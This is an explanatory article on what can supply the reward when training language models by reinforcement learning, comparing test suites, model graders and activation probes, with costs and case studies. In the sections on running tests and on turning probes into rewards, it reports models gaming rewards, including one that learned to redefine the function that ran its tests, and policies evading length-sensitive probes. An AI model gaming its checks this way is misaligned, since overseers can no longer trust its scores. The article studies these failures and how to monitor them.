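# Choosing between a probe, a model grader and an external verifier as a training reward

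## What can supply the reward when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own outputs. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In a later stage, its developers give it tasks, score its answers, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They don't have to write example answers for the model to copy, but someone has to supply the score, or reward, and for most tasks supplying it is the hard part.

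The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete output from it, whether a paragraph or an hour of actions at a computer, is called a rollout. For example, a policy that fixes software bugs receives a bug report and a copy of the code, runs commands and edits files over many turns, and ends with a patch, which is a set of code changes. To set the reward, its developers could run the project's tests on the patch, have a second language model grade it, or use a probe, a small classifier that works from the numbers inside a language model while that model processes the patch.

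### The training loop

A common form of the loop is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to do mathematics. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same task, and each rollout gets a score. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

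advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The training algorithm then changes the weights to make tokens (word fragments) more probable if they came from rollouts with a positive advantage and less probable if they came from rollouts with a negative one. The updated policy produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the policy writes four patches for one bug. Patch A passes the tests and scores 1, while the other three fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four had failed, every score would equal the average and every advantage would be zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with equal scores provides almost no training signal, however many of its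 rollouts were wrong.

The group average acts as a baseline, a standard for what counts as a good result on this task. PPO, an older method, gets its baseline from a second network that is typically about as large as the policy and is trained alongside it. GRPO doesn't need this network because it computes the baseline from the scores already used to reward the rollouts. Real groups are larger than four; *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used 64 rollouts per question.

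Most versions of the loop also include a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy at the start of training. For each token, GRPO estimates the penalty as r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 25 percent to 50 percent, the penalty is 0.19; if it has raised it from 1 percent to 50 percent, the penalty is 2.9. A coefficient sets how much this counts against the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and describes the penalty as the standard guard against over-optimising a learned reward. The penalty also limits how much the policy learns, because it keeps the policy close to its starting point.

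### Running the tests

An external verifier checks an output against the world or a formal rule. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a production service for this kind of training, describes the usual routine for bug fixes. When the model being trained stops, the training program extracts its patch, applies it to a clean copy of the code in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and runs the tests there. The results determine the reward, which in the simplest scheme is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not.

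A test suite checks behaviour, meaning whether the code runs and gives the right result on the cases somebody wrote down. Each score takes seconds or minutes of execution, which is often less time than the rollout itself. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, timed 7,680 bug-fixing rollouts under three sources of reward, one of them test execution. Producing a rollout took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it took between 41 and 180 seconds. Formal verification can be quick too. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the verifier checks a proof that a program meets its specification, and each check had a limit of 30 or 90 seconds. A training step of the larger model took about an hour, and the checks were not the bottleneck.

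Preparing tests often takes more work than running them. Every project needs its own environment with the right dependencies and a working test suite, and many real codebases have neither. Verification is also very slow when it requires long runs. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write practice tasks of the right difficulty for another model. The direct way to score such a task is to have the other model attempt it several times, and on software tasks a single attempt can take tens of minutes.

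Tests miss anything they weren't written to check. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, add that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported bug. A pass/fail result also cannot distinguish a clean fix from an ugly one. Sometimes the policy can also tamper with the tests. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small open model on programming problems where an answer could redefine the function that ran the tests. The model learned to do this without being prompted to. This is gaming, or reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

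### Asking a model grader

A model grader is a language model that is prompted or trained to score another model's output. To grade a bug fix, it might receive the bug report, the patch and perhaps a known good patch for comparison. Shum and colleagues trained their grader to answer with a single token, YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. It ranges from 0 to 1, so it can distinguish between patches that a test suite would score the same.

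Each score from a model grader requires a call to a large model, often over a very long text. Shum and colleagues' grader has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and it reads the record of the whole bug-fixing session. It could score only 12.5 percent of those sessions with a context window of 32,000 tokens, but 99.5 percent with 128,000. Zeng and colleagues' grader, *Dockerless*, does more work per score. It writes two to four questions about the patch, sends a helper agent to search the codebase for an answer to each, and then gives a verdict. It was the slowest of their three sources of reward, but took only 7.2 percent of the time per rollout.

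Graders of this kind don't run the patch. They infer from text what the code would do, so they can score a bad patch too high or a good one too low. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a fix to the plotting library matplotlib passed the tests but looked unlike the reference patch. An earlier grader that did not search the codebase gave it 0.035, while *Dockerless* gave it 0.996.

A grader's score is therefore a proxy reward, a cheap score that stands in for the quality really wanted. Detailed instructions do not change that. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), graders work through a written checklist for each prompt, and the paper's point is that training still optimises the policy to pass the checklist as applied, whatever the checklist was supposed to capture. (Tests are a proxy as well, though usually a closer one.) Here are the four patches again, with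 invented grader scores beside the test results:

| Patch | Test score | Advantage from tests | Grader score | Advantage from grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | +1.73 | 0.9 | +1.30 |
| B | 0 | −0.58 | 0.7 | +0.65 |
| C | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.97 |
| D | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.97 |

B is a broken patch that looks plausible. The grader correctly ranks it below A, but B's score of 0.7 is above the group average of 0.5, so training makes patches like B more likely.

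### Reading a probe

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines it, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and averages the sums over the tokens. The model whose activations the probe uses is called the reader model.

Fitting a probe's weights requires labelled examples. For bug fixes, that means collecting a set of patches, running the tests once on each to label it as passing or failing, putting each through the reader model and saving the activations. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best separate the two groups and converts the weighted sum into a probability. *The cognitive companion* (2026) fitted probes this way to detect when a model's reasoning was deteriorating.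 Each probe took 2,560 numbers as input, and the experiment tried four layers and kept the one whose probe best separated good cases from bad.

Such a classifier is tiny. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares a linear probe with 5,377 parameters against commercial language models that it estimates at around 8 billion. Almost all the compute for a score goes to one forward pass, a single run of the text through the reader model with no new text written. If the reader is also the model producing the text, it needs no extra pass, and *The cognitive companion* measured no added overhead. A grader that answers with one token also needs little more than one forward pass, so a probe may save little by comparison. The probe needs clearly less compute when its reader is much smaller than the grader, or when the grader has to reason or search before it answers.

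Like a grader, a probe never runs the code, and it can use only what the reader model represents. If the activations don't distinguish a correct loop from one that stops a step early, no choice of probe weights will recover the difference. A probe also learns whatever separated its labelled examples, so if the passing patches were mostly short, it may have learned to detect shortness. Researchers, including Wolf and colleagues, have still used probes as rewards.

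### Measuring the quality of a score

The performance of a grader or probe is usually summarized by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues, Zeng and colleagues measured 0.81 for *Dockerless* and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 with a simple grading prompt.

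AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration concerns their size: among outputs that score 0.8, about 80 percent should be right. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bands by score and averages the gap between each band's typical score and its actual success rate. Shum and colleagues showed why a single measure of a grader is not enough. They compared two graders that were almost equally good at picking the best of many attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training with one as the reward improved smoothly, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The grader that worked had an AUC higher by 0.095 and a calibration error a third as large. Since the two differed on both measures, the comparison does not settle which mattered more. In a loop like GRPO, miscalibration does damage when it favours some patches over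 others. Adding 0.2 to every score in a group is harmless because it leaves the advantages unchanged.

To get a yes or no answer to a question such as "is this rollout cheating?", developers pick a threshold and flag everything that scores above it. Recall is the share of true cases the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other cases it flags. Wong and colleagues set their thresholds for a false positive rate of 5 percent. At that rate, if 100 of 1,000 rollouts involve cheating and recall is 80 percent, the detector flags 80 cheating rollouts and 45 honest ones.

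A high AUC does not guarantee high recall. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect false claims in a model's writing, and it reached an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. In use, at a fixed threshold, it caught 56 percent of the false claims, and 85 percent of the claims it flagged were false. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the task was harder in use, where a second probe had to locate the claims first.

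### Rewards, monitors and reader models

The same probe can serve as a reward or only as a monitor. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) estimates from a model's activations whether the model is gaming its task as it writes. If developers only log that estimate or show it to a person, training does not optimize against it. If they subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor fires, as Wong and colleagues did, the monitor becomes part of the reward.

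A probe can also help with training without supplying the reward. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a probe on the policy's activations predicts the verifier's average reward for a prompt. This prediction replaces the group average as the baseline, and the verifier still scores the rollouts.

The probe can read activations from the policy itself (a live reader) or from a copy that training never changes (a frozen reader). A live reader needs no extra forward pass, but training changes its activations, possibly in ways that raise the probe's score without improving the patches. Wolf and colleagues used a frozen reader so that the reward would depend only on the text the policy produced. This requires keeping a second model in memory and running an extra forward pass per rollout. Even with a frozen reader and an accurate probe, training can fail because the policy can still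 find text that the probe overrates. Wolf and colleagues also warn that a fixed probe can get worse as the policy drifts away from the examples used to train the probe.

A reward signal that takes less compute allows more training, but more training gives the model more chances to exploit the signal's errors. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained its first model for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million scores. At that volume, even a small saving in compute per score or a small flaw in the reward matters a great deal. If one rollout in a thousand used a trick that fooled the reward, the trick would appear about 5,300 times even at a constant rate, and the rate would rise because training reinforces the trick each time it beats the group average. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks and relied on fixed rules, such as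 matching a known answer or running test cases. It did use learned rewards for general conversation, where no such rules exist, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to gaming.

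## How is a probe turned into a reward?

Some tasks can't be scored by a fixed rule. For example, finding the false claims in a model's biography of a baseball player requires looking them up, and a person or a large model with web search is too slow and expensive to do that for millions of rollouts. Developers can instead run this check on a limited set of outputs, fit a probe to predict the results, and then train the policy on the probe's predictions.

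### The recipe

1. Sample outputs from the policy before training starts, on the kind of prompts that training will use. The set needs good and bad outputs, because the probe learns from the contrast.
2. Label each output with the expensive grader, which could be a test suite, a person, or a strong model that can search the web.
3. Run the labelled outputs through the reader model, save the activations and fit the probe. Keep some labelled outputs back, to measure how well the probe does on text it wasn't fitted to.
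4. Freeze the probe and the reader model, so that the same text always gets the same score.
5. Start training. The policy writes new rollouts, the reader processes each one, and the probe's estimate of the chance that the rollout is good becomes the reward.
6. Turn the rewards into advantages, update the policy, and go back to step 5.

Wolf and colleagues followed much the same steps to score practice tasks. The main design choice, in step 3, is how to reduce the activations of thousands of tokens to one score. Wong and colleagues first tried averaging over the tokens or using only the last one. These probes were very sensitive to response length, and the policy easily evaded them as its responses grew longer during training. When probes scored each token separately, the scores did not combine well over long responses. Attention pooling worked, using learned weights that let a few informative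 tokens count for more than the rest.

### Why a model may represent what it doesn't state

A probe can detect a false claim only if the reader model represents the claim as false. The reader is often a copy of the model that wrote the claim, and it seems unlikely that a model would write a claim it represents as false.

Prasad and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. People also ask language models for fiction, so a model may invent a detail because nothing has established that the task calls for facts. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers whether or not they were true. The part of the network that checks a fact may also have little influence on the part that produces the next word. A probe also has the simpler advantage of reading the finished claim, while the model had to choose each word before moving on to the next.

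Experiments in mathematics give direct evidence for the general idea. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) fitted small networks to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be right. At the end of a response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, and the networks needed less than 1 percent of the activations in a layer. Setting the most predictive 1 percent to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on a maths test from 75 percent to 20 percent, averaged over the four layers they tried. Zeroing a random 1 percent hardly changed it. Xu and colleagues treat this intervention as preliminary, partly because the activations they zeroed may just have been unusually large. A probe reward needs only the prediction result, which doesn't depend on the intervention.

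### An earlier form: choosing between outputs

A probe's score can improve a model's answers without training the model. In *Q-Probe*, Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) sampled programs from the open model Code-LLaMA-7B for 464 programming problems, ran tests to label them, and fitted a linear probe to the model's activations. For a new problem, the model writes several programs and the procedure picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/β). A smaller β favours high scores more strongly. If two programs score 0.9 and 0.2, the procedure picks the higher-scoring one about 80 percent of the time when β is 0.5, and almost always when β is 0.1.

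Li and colleagues' best probe gave 17 percent higher accuracy than the model alone on a standard set of short programming problems. Fitting the probe so that the final choice passed the tests worked better than fitting it to predict each test result.

They also proved a link to reinforcement learning. As the number of sampled programs grows, the chance of ending up with a given program approaches

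new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score/β)

and this is exactly the policy that maximises the average probe score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. So choosing among enough samples gives the same result, in the limit, as perfect training on the probe's score with a KL penalty. The difference is in when the developer pays. Fitting the probe takes seconds, where even a cheap form of fine-tuning takes hours, but every answer afterwards requires a whole batch of samples.

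### Training a model to correct false claims

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used the full recipe to reduce hallucinations, false claims that language models make up. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to revisit claims that a probe had flagged and correct or retract them. For instance, in one biography the model called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion. A correction adds that he won seven, while a retraction says only that the model isn't sure of the number and that the reader should check it.

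To get labels, the researchers had Gemma write four long answers to each of about 21,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from these answers, checked each one twice with web search, and found 23 percent unsupported. Gemma then got each unsupported claim back, with a note that a grader had flagged it, and had to maintain, correct or retract it. Gemini graded about 660,000 of the corrections and retractions. Gemma maintained the claim 39 percent of the time. Only 15 percent of its corrections fixed the error, while 69 percent of its retractions withdrew the right thing.

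These labels went into four probes, all fitted to the activations of the original Gemma:

| Probe | What it predicts | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Localisation | whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | whether a claim is false | 0.94 |
| Correction | whether a correction fixes the claim | 0.88 |
| Retraction | whether a retraction withdraws the right thing | 0.88 |

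The four probes are more elaborate than linear probes. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer (the type of network that language models use), and the other three use attention pooling.

At each training step, the policy wrote new answers. The localisation and classification probes flagged claims estimated to be at least 70 percent likely to be false, and the policy made 32 attempts to deal with each one. The correction or retraction probe scored each attempt from the activations of the frozen original Gemma, and the 32 attempts at each claim formed the group for calculating advantages. Each step used 32,768 scores, and training ran for 360 steps.

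The reward combined the probe's score with checks from a model grader. The grader, frozen Gemma, judged whether each attempt was readable and specific. An unreadable or overlong attempt got −0.2 and a vague one got 0. An attempt that passed these checks got the probe's probability, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. Because retractions are easier to write than corrections, the training program multiplied the rewards for retractions by 0.65 and adjusted them further to keep the mix near 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

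### Where the 58 percent comes from

On 999 held-out prompts, the full system left 58 percent fewer false claims than the original Gemma, with Gemini, the source of the training labels, again doing the grading. The total has three parts:

- 10 points come from the policy itself. The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained one made about 15.8 with no probe attached.
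- 35 points come from placing corrections in the text while the policy is still writing. The later parts of the answer then contain fewer false claims, and the number falls to about 9.6 per answer. The policy doesn't go on to build on a claim it has just withdrawn, and seeing itself corrected seems to make it more careful.
- 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves, which deal with some of the false claims that remain.

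Someone who used only the trained weights, without the probes, would therefore get the 10 percent reduction in false claims, not the 58 percent. When the original Gemma wrote with the same probes flagging its claims and its own untrained corrections placed in the text, false claims fell by about 31 percent. The trained policy in the same arrangement reduced them by about 57 percent, or 58 percent when the reward probes also helped choose among 32 attempts at each correction. Reinforcement learning on the probe's scores thus added about 26 points to the reduction from using the probes as a monitor.

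The full results also show that training made the policy give up true claims. The classification probe wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original Gemma kept nearly 40 percent of these claims, while the trained policy corrected or retracted practically all of them. This is unsurprising, because the reward rules gave positive scores only to corrections and retractions, and most flagged claims were false. The 13 points already account for these mistaken changes. In about 3 percent of answers, a wrong correction near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy said it was unfamiliar with the case and then kept retracting what it wrote about it.

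The policy made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not reduce its false claims by saying less. It also did about as well as before on most standard benchmarks. The reward probes picked equally good corrections whether they used the trained policy's activations or the frozen copy's, so the finished system needs to run only one model. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign that the policy had learned to evade the probes, a common objection to training on them, though they think further training could change that.

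### Asking the same model in words

Prasad and colleagues tested whether Gemma could grade corrections itself, without probes on its activations, by asking it to score them from 1 to 10. They had the untrained model write 256 attempts at dealing with each flagged claim, then used either the probes or the written grades to help select one. A single attempt dealt properly with 17 percent of the false claims, compared with 22 percent when selecting by Gemma's grades and about 34 percent when selecting by the probes. When they used the written grades as the training reward in an earlier version of the project, the policy ended up making more false claims.

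This supports the idea that the activations hold information that the model's stated judgement leaves out. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's labels, while Gemma as a grader had only a prompt. Some of the gap may therefore come from the labels. In an early experiment, fine-tuning Gemma on the same data to write corrections improved its rate of successful corrections by only 2 to 4 percent.

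### What the scores and the labels cost

The first 300 training steps required about 9.8 million scores. Collecting them took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs at $2.40 per GPU-hour, or $3,818. Gemini would have cost $344,064 at $35 per thousand web searches, about ninety times as much. The Gemini figure is a low estimate because it counts only the search fee and assumes one search per score.

The $3,818 is also incomplete, since it covers only the scoring during training and leaves out the labels used to fit the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, which is about a million requests, and then graded another 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same $35 per thousand, and assuming one charge per request, the labels would have cost roughly $58,000, or fifteen times as much as the scoring. Counting them shrinks the advantage over Gemini from about ninety times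 to between five and six. (About $35,000 of the label bill went on checking claims. A run that used Gemini for the reward would have had to pay this too if it relied on the same probes to find the claims.)

### Internal signals that need no labels

Labels made up most of the bill, so a signal that is already inside the model and needs no labels would be attractive. Researchers have proposed several. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses one that comes close, the probability of a known correct answer. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The training program then replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer and records the probability that the policy gives to each token of it. Good reasoning should make the right answer more probable, so the reward is the average of these probabilities minus the same average computed without any reasoning, with a floor of zero.

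Averaging the token probabilities keeps a small change in one of them from having a large effect on the reward. Suppose the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and a slightly different line of reasoning raises the first to 0.05. Multiplying the three would make the reward five times as large, while the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues dropped the averaging, the score on a test of applying theorems fell from 55 to 34.

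With averaging, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6 when trained with a rule-based verifier and 52.0 with a specially trained grader. The margins are small, but the method did at least as well without a verifier. It still needs a reference answer for every question.

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, trained models using only the questions, without the correct answers. For each output, they calculated the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that output more likely. A small gradient suggests that the output already fits the model well, so the output earns a high reward. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems, this method raised the average maths score from 42.6 to 69.8, compared with 67.1 for training on the correct answers.

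Wen and colleagues had to correct the signal for length, because the gradient they used is averaged over tokens and tends to shrink as an output gets longer. Without the correction, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write longer and longer outputs, and its average maths score was 20.7 instead of 59.1. They also trained a model on its own confidence, and its accuracy drifted downward late in the run.

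He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same decline with all five label-free rewards they tested, including several measures of confidence and a majority vote among the model's own answers. Performance rose at first and then fell. With the majority vote, accuracy at first kept up with training on the true answers, but later dropped while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways. For example, rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, while rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition.

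Their explanation uses the formula that Li and colleagues derived for choosing between outputs. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time, so the majority vote scores that answer 1 and all others 0. With β at 0.5, the best policy for this reward gives that answer 92 percent of the time. Repeating the process from that policy raises the figure to 99 percent. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction, and the calculation is the same whether or not the answer is right. He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and for 22 of them training only made the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often.

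A reward of this kind can therefore help only under certain conditions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for rewards based on low uncertainty: the model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness. A probe fitted to labels is less restricted. If true and false claims produce different activations, the probe can learn from the labels to give a confident falsehood a low score, which a reward for confidence cannot do. Like the labels, Yu and colleagues' reference answers add information from outside the model.

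The gradient reward has no such outside source, and it was not among the five that He and colleagues tested. Wen and colleagues found it more stable than the confidence reward, but their runs lasted fewer than 200 steps. They therefore don't show whether it would remain stable for 1,000 steps, the point at which He and colleagues' best settings collapsed.

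## When does a probe save money once its labels are counted?

Using a probe moves much of the spending to the start of a project, when the developers buy labels from the expensive verifier. In the hallucination project, counting the labels cut the saving from about ninetyfold to between five- and sixfold. In a project with fewer rollouts, the labels can cost more than the probe saves.

### The break-even point

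Let v be the price of one verifier score and p the price of one probe score. Training scores N rollouts, fitting the probe takes L labels from the verifier, and a final audit runs the verifier on A outputs from the finished model. The two bills are:

verifier as reward: N·v

probe as reward: L·v + N·p + A·v

The probe is cheaper when

N > (L + A)·v / (v − p)

Suppose a verifier score costs $0.50 and a probe score costs $0.005, and the developers use the verifier to label 10,000 outputs and audit 1,000. The probe then saves money only if the run has more than 11,000 × 0.50 / 0.495, or about 11,100, rollouts. A run with 100,000 rollouts would cost $50,000 with the verifier and $6,000 with the probe, including labels and audits. At 8,000 rollouts the verifier would be cheaper, at $4,000 compared with $5,540 for the probe.

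When the probe is far cheaper than the verifier, the break-even point is close to L + A whatever the verifier costs. At $50 per verifier score it would be 11,001 rollouts, so a more expensive verifier increases the saving but barely lowers the break-even point. At $0.01 per score the break-even point rises to 22,000 rollouts, and if the verifier costs no more than the probe, the probe never saves money. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, accordingly recommends basing the reward on execution wherever compiler or test feedback is cheap.

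The formula slightly understates the probe's savings. Developers who train on the verifier usually want a final evaluation too, in which case A cancels out. One set of labels can also serve several runs. In the example, two runs of 8,000 rollouts would cost $8,000 with the verifier and $6,080 with the probe.

### Costs outside the formula

The formula includes the cost of labelling only once, but training may change the policy so much that its outputs no longer resemble the labelled ones. The developers then have to label new outputs and refit the probe. Four extra rounds of 5,000 labels would raise the break-even point in the example from 11,100 rollouts to 31,300.

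A failed run can cost more than all the labels. Suppose that generating the 100,000 rollouts and updating the weights costs $20,000, whichever reward is used. The full bill is then $70,000 with the verifier and $26,000 with the probe. If half of all probe runs fail the audit, the developers need two runs on average and pay $47,000, assuming they can reuse the labels. If three quarters fail, they need four runs on average and pay $89,000, of which $80,000 goes to generating rollouts and updating the weights.

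Time is separate from money. As *Sandman* explains, training programs often update the policy on finished groups while other rollouts continue, which can hide the wait for a sandbox. But a waiting rollout still occupies a slot, so fewer rollouts may finish per hour. In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) timed a label-free reward that scores an answer by how close its last activation is to the centre of its group. On primary-school maths problems, one pass through the training data took a 4-billion-parameter model 658 minutes with this reward, 1,412 minutes with GPT-4o as the grader, and 651 minutes with a simple rule that checked the answer. The activation-based reward took about half as long as the grader but saved no time over the rule. The saving over the grader depends on the limit of two grader queries per second that Zhang and colleagues simulated.

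Either a probe or a verifier can use less memory. A verifier that is a language model needs its own GPUs during training, and the probe's reader model may too. In the software engineering runs described below, the reader had 27 billion parameters and occupied eight GPUs.

### PROPEL: training a model to write practice tasks

Wolf and colleagues worked on a problem where the true reward is unusually expensive. They trained a generator, a model that writes practice tasks for another model, the solver. A task is useful practice only if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For code and mathematics, they counted a task as useful if the solver got it right in one, two or three of eight attempts.

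A single attempt can't show whether a task meets this standard, and even eight can show it only roughly. If the solver's true success rate on a task is 25 percent, the task will be labeled useful after eight attempts 79 percent of the time. If the true rate is 60 percent, which means the task is too easy, it will still be labeled useful 17 percent of the time. Fewer attempts would save money but make the labels noisier.

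The PROPEL method runs the solver only before training, to label a pool of the original generator's tasks for the probe, and after training, to evaluate the result. During training, a cheap check first tests whether each new task is valid, for example whether its code runs. An invalid task gets a reward of −0.2. A valid task goes through a frozen copy of the original generator, and its reward is the probe's raw score before conversion to a probability. Raw scores separate tasks more widely than probabilities do, because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. This combination produced useful tasks at least as well as versions that dropped the validity check or used a clipped probability.

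Wolf and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of task:

- **Code:** The generator, with 4 billion parameters, writes a Python function, ten inputs and a hint. The solver sees the hint and five input-output pairs, and must write a function that gives the right outputs for the other five inputs.
- **Mathematics:** The same generator writes a competition-style problem. Nobody has checked the answer in advance, so two other models attempt the problem twice each, and it counts only if all four answers agree.
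- **Software engineering:** A 27-billion-parameter generator works in a real code repository and plants a bug that makes a passing test fail. A solver of the same size gets three attempts to fix it, each lasting up to 30 minutes. The bug is useful if some but not all of the attempts succeed.

| Task | Solver parameters | Useful before training | Useful after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 3 billion | 10.1% | 20.0% |
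| Code | 7 billion | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | 7 billion | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Software engineering, repositories used in training | 27 billion | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Software engineering, new repositories | 27 billion | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The share of useful tasks rose in every row, but the software engineering results are less impressive in detail and rest on few bugs (61 before training on the new repositories). On those repositories, the share of bugs that the solver fixed every time fell from 72 to 20 percent, but the share that it never fixed rose from 18 to 61 percent, so most of the shift was from too easy to too hard.

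### Comparison with the true reward

For code tasks and the smaller solver, Wolf and colleagues also trained a generator on the true reward, running the solver eight times on each valid task. Thirty training steps used 53,664 solver trials and raised the share of useful tasks by 3.95 percentage points. PROPEL raised it by 9.86 points and used a reported 22,592 trials, all before training.

The validity figures suggest why training on an approximation of the reward beat training on the true reward. Before training, 66.5 percent of the generator's tasks were valid and 10.1 percent were useful, so about 15 percent of the valid tasks were useful. Training on the true reward raised validity to 91 percent, but the useful share of valid tasks stayed between 15 and 16 percent. That generator had learned to write valid tasks but almost nothing about difficulty. PROPEL reached the same validity and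 raised the useful share of valid tasks to 22 percent. The improvement in validity alone would have produced nearly 4 points of PROPEL's 9.86-point gain in useful tasks.

The true reward was a yes or no, and training compared tasks in groups of four. When one task in ten is useful, a group of four contains no useful task about 65 percent of the time, and then the true reward can't favour one valid task over another. The probe gives each valid task its own score, so it nearly always ranks them. The solver's same eight attempts could also support a graded reward, such as one that falls with distance from the target band. The comparison therefore shows only that the probe beat this particular solver-based reward over 30 steps.

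### What the 22,592 trials cover

The balanced dataset for this probe had 3,530 tasks, half useful and half not. Running eight trials on each of 80 percent of those tasks (2,824) gives 22,592 trials, which exactly matches the published figure. That figure therefore appears to count only the tasks used to fit the probe. Including the 20 percent held out for choosing and testing it brings the total to 28,240 trials.

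Labeling may have taken more solver trials than the balanced dataset suggests. Useful tasks were rare, so Wolf and colleagues discarded surplus useless ones to get equal numbers, but they could only know that a task was useless after the solver had attempted it. If the pool resembled the generator's usual output, in which 10.1 percent of tasks were useful, they would have needed about 17,500 generated tasks to find 1,765 useful ones. About 11,600 of the 17,500 would have been valid, and eight trials on each would make about 93,000 trials, compared with 53,664 for training on the solver directly.

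On that estimate, PROPEL would have used more solver trials than the true reward for a single run. Over two or more runs it would have used fewer, since two runs with the true reward would take about 107,000 trials. Wolf and colleagues used the probe for three runs with different random seeds and for several further experiments, so the whole project probably did save trials. A developer planning only one run may not save any.

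This problem gets worse as the wanted quality gets rarer. Only 5.3 percent of tasks were useful for the 7-billion-parameter solver, and the same calculation gives about 120,000 trials for its smaller dataset. Developers could reduce the cost by ending a task's trials at the fourth success, which already rules the task out.

The saving looks more secure in software engineering, where Wolf and colleagues kept the surplus useless examples and gave the rare useful ones more weight in fitting. The pool contained 2,399 bugs with at least one completed solver trial, so at three attempts each the labels took at least 7,200 trials. Training produced 256 bug-writing attempts in each of 30 steps, and roughly 60 percent of them gave a valid bug. Scoring those with the solver, also at three attempts each, would have taken about 14,000 trials. Training with the probe still required running the repository's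 tests on every planted bug to check that it was valid.

### Why weak probes were useful

The probes that produced these gains were not very accurate. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of useful tasks and the share of useless tasks that a probe classifies correctly.

Some of the error must come from the labels, since eight attempts often put a task on the wrong side of the threshold. Predicting success in advance is also hard in itself. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) fitted linear probes to predict problem difficulty in 60 model variants. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted whether a model would succeed from its activations before it started to answer. It found that prediction can get harder when the model reasons at length. In one test on a 20-billion-parameter model set to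 reason extensively, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76.

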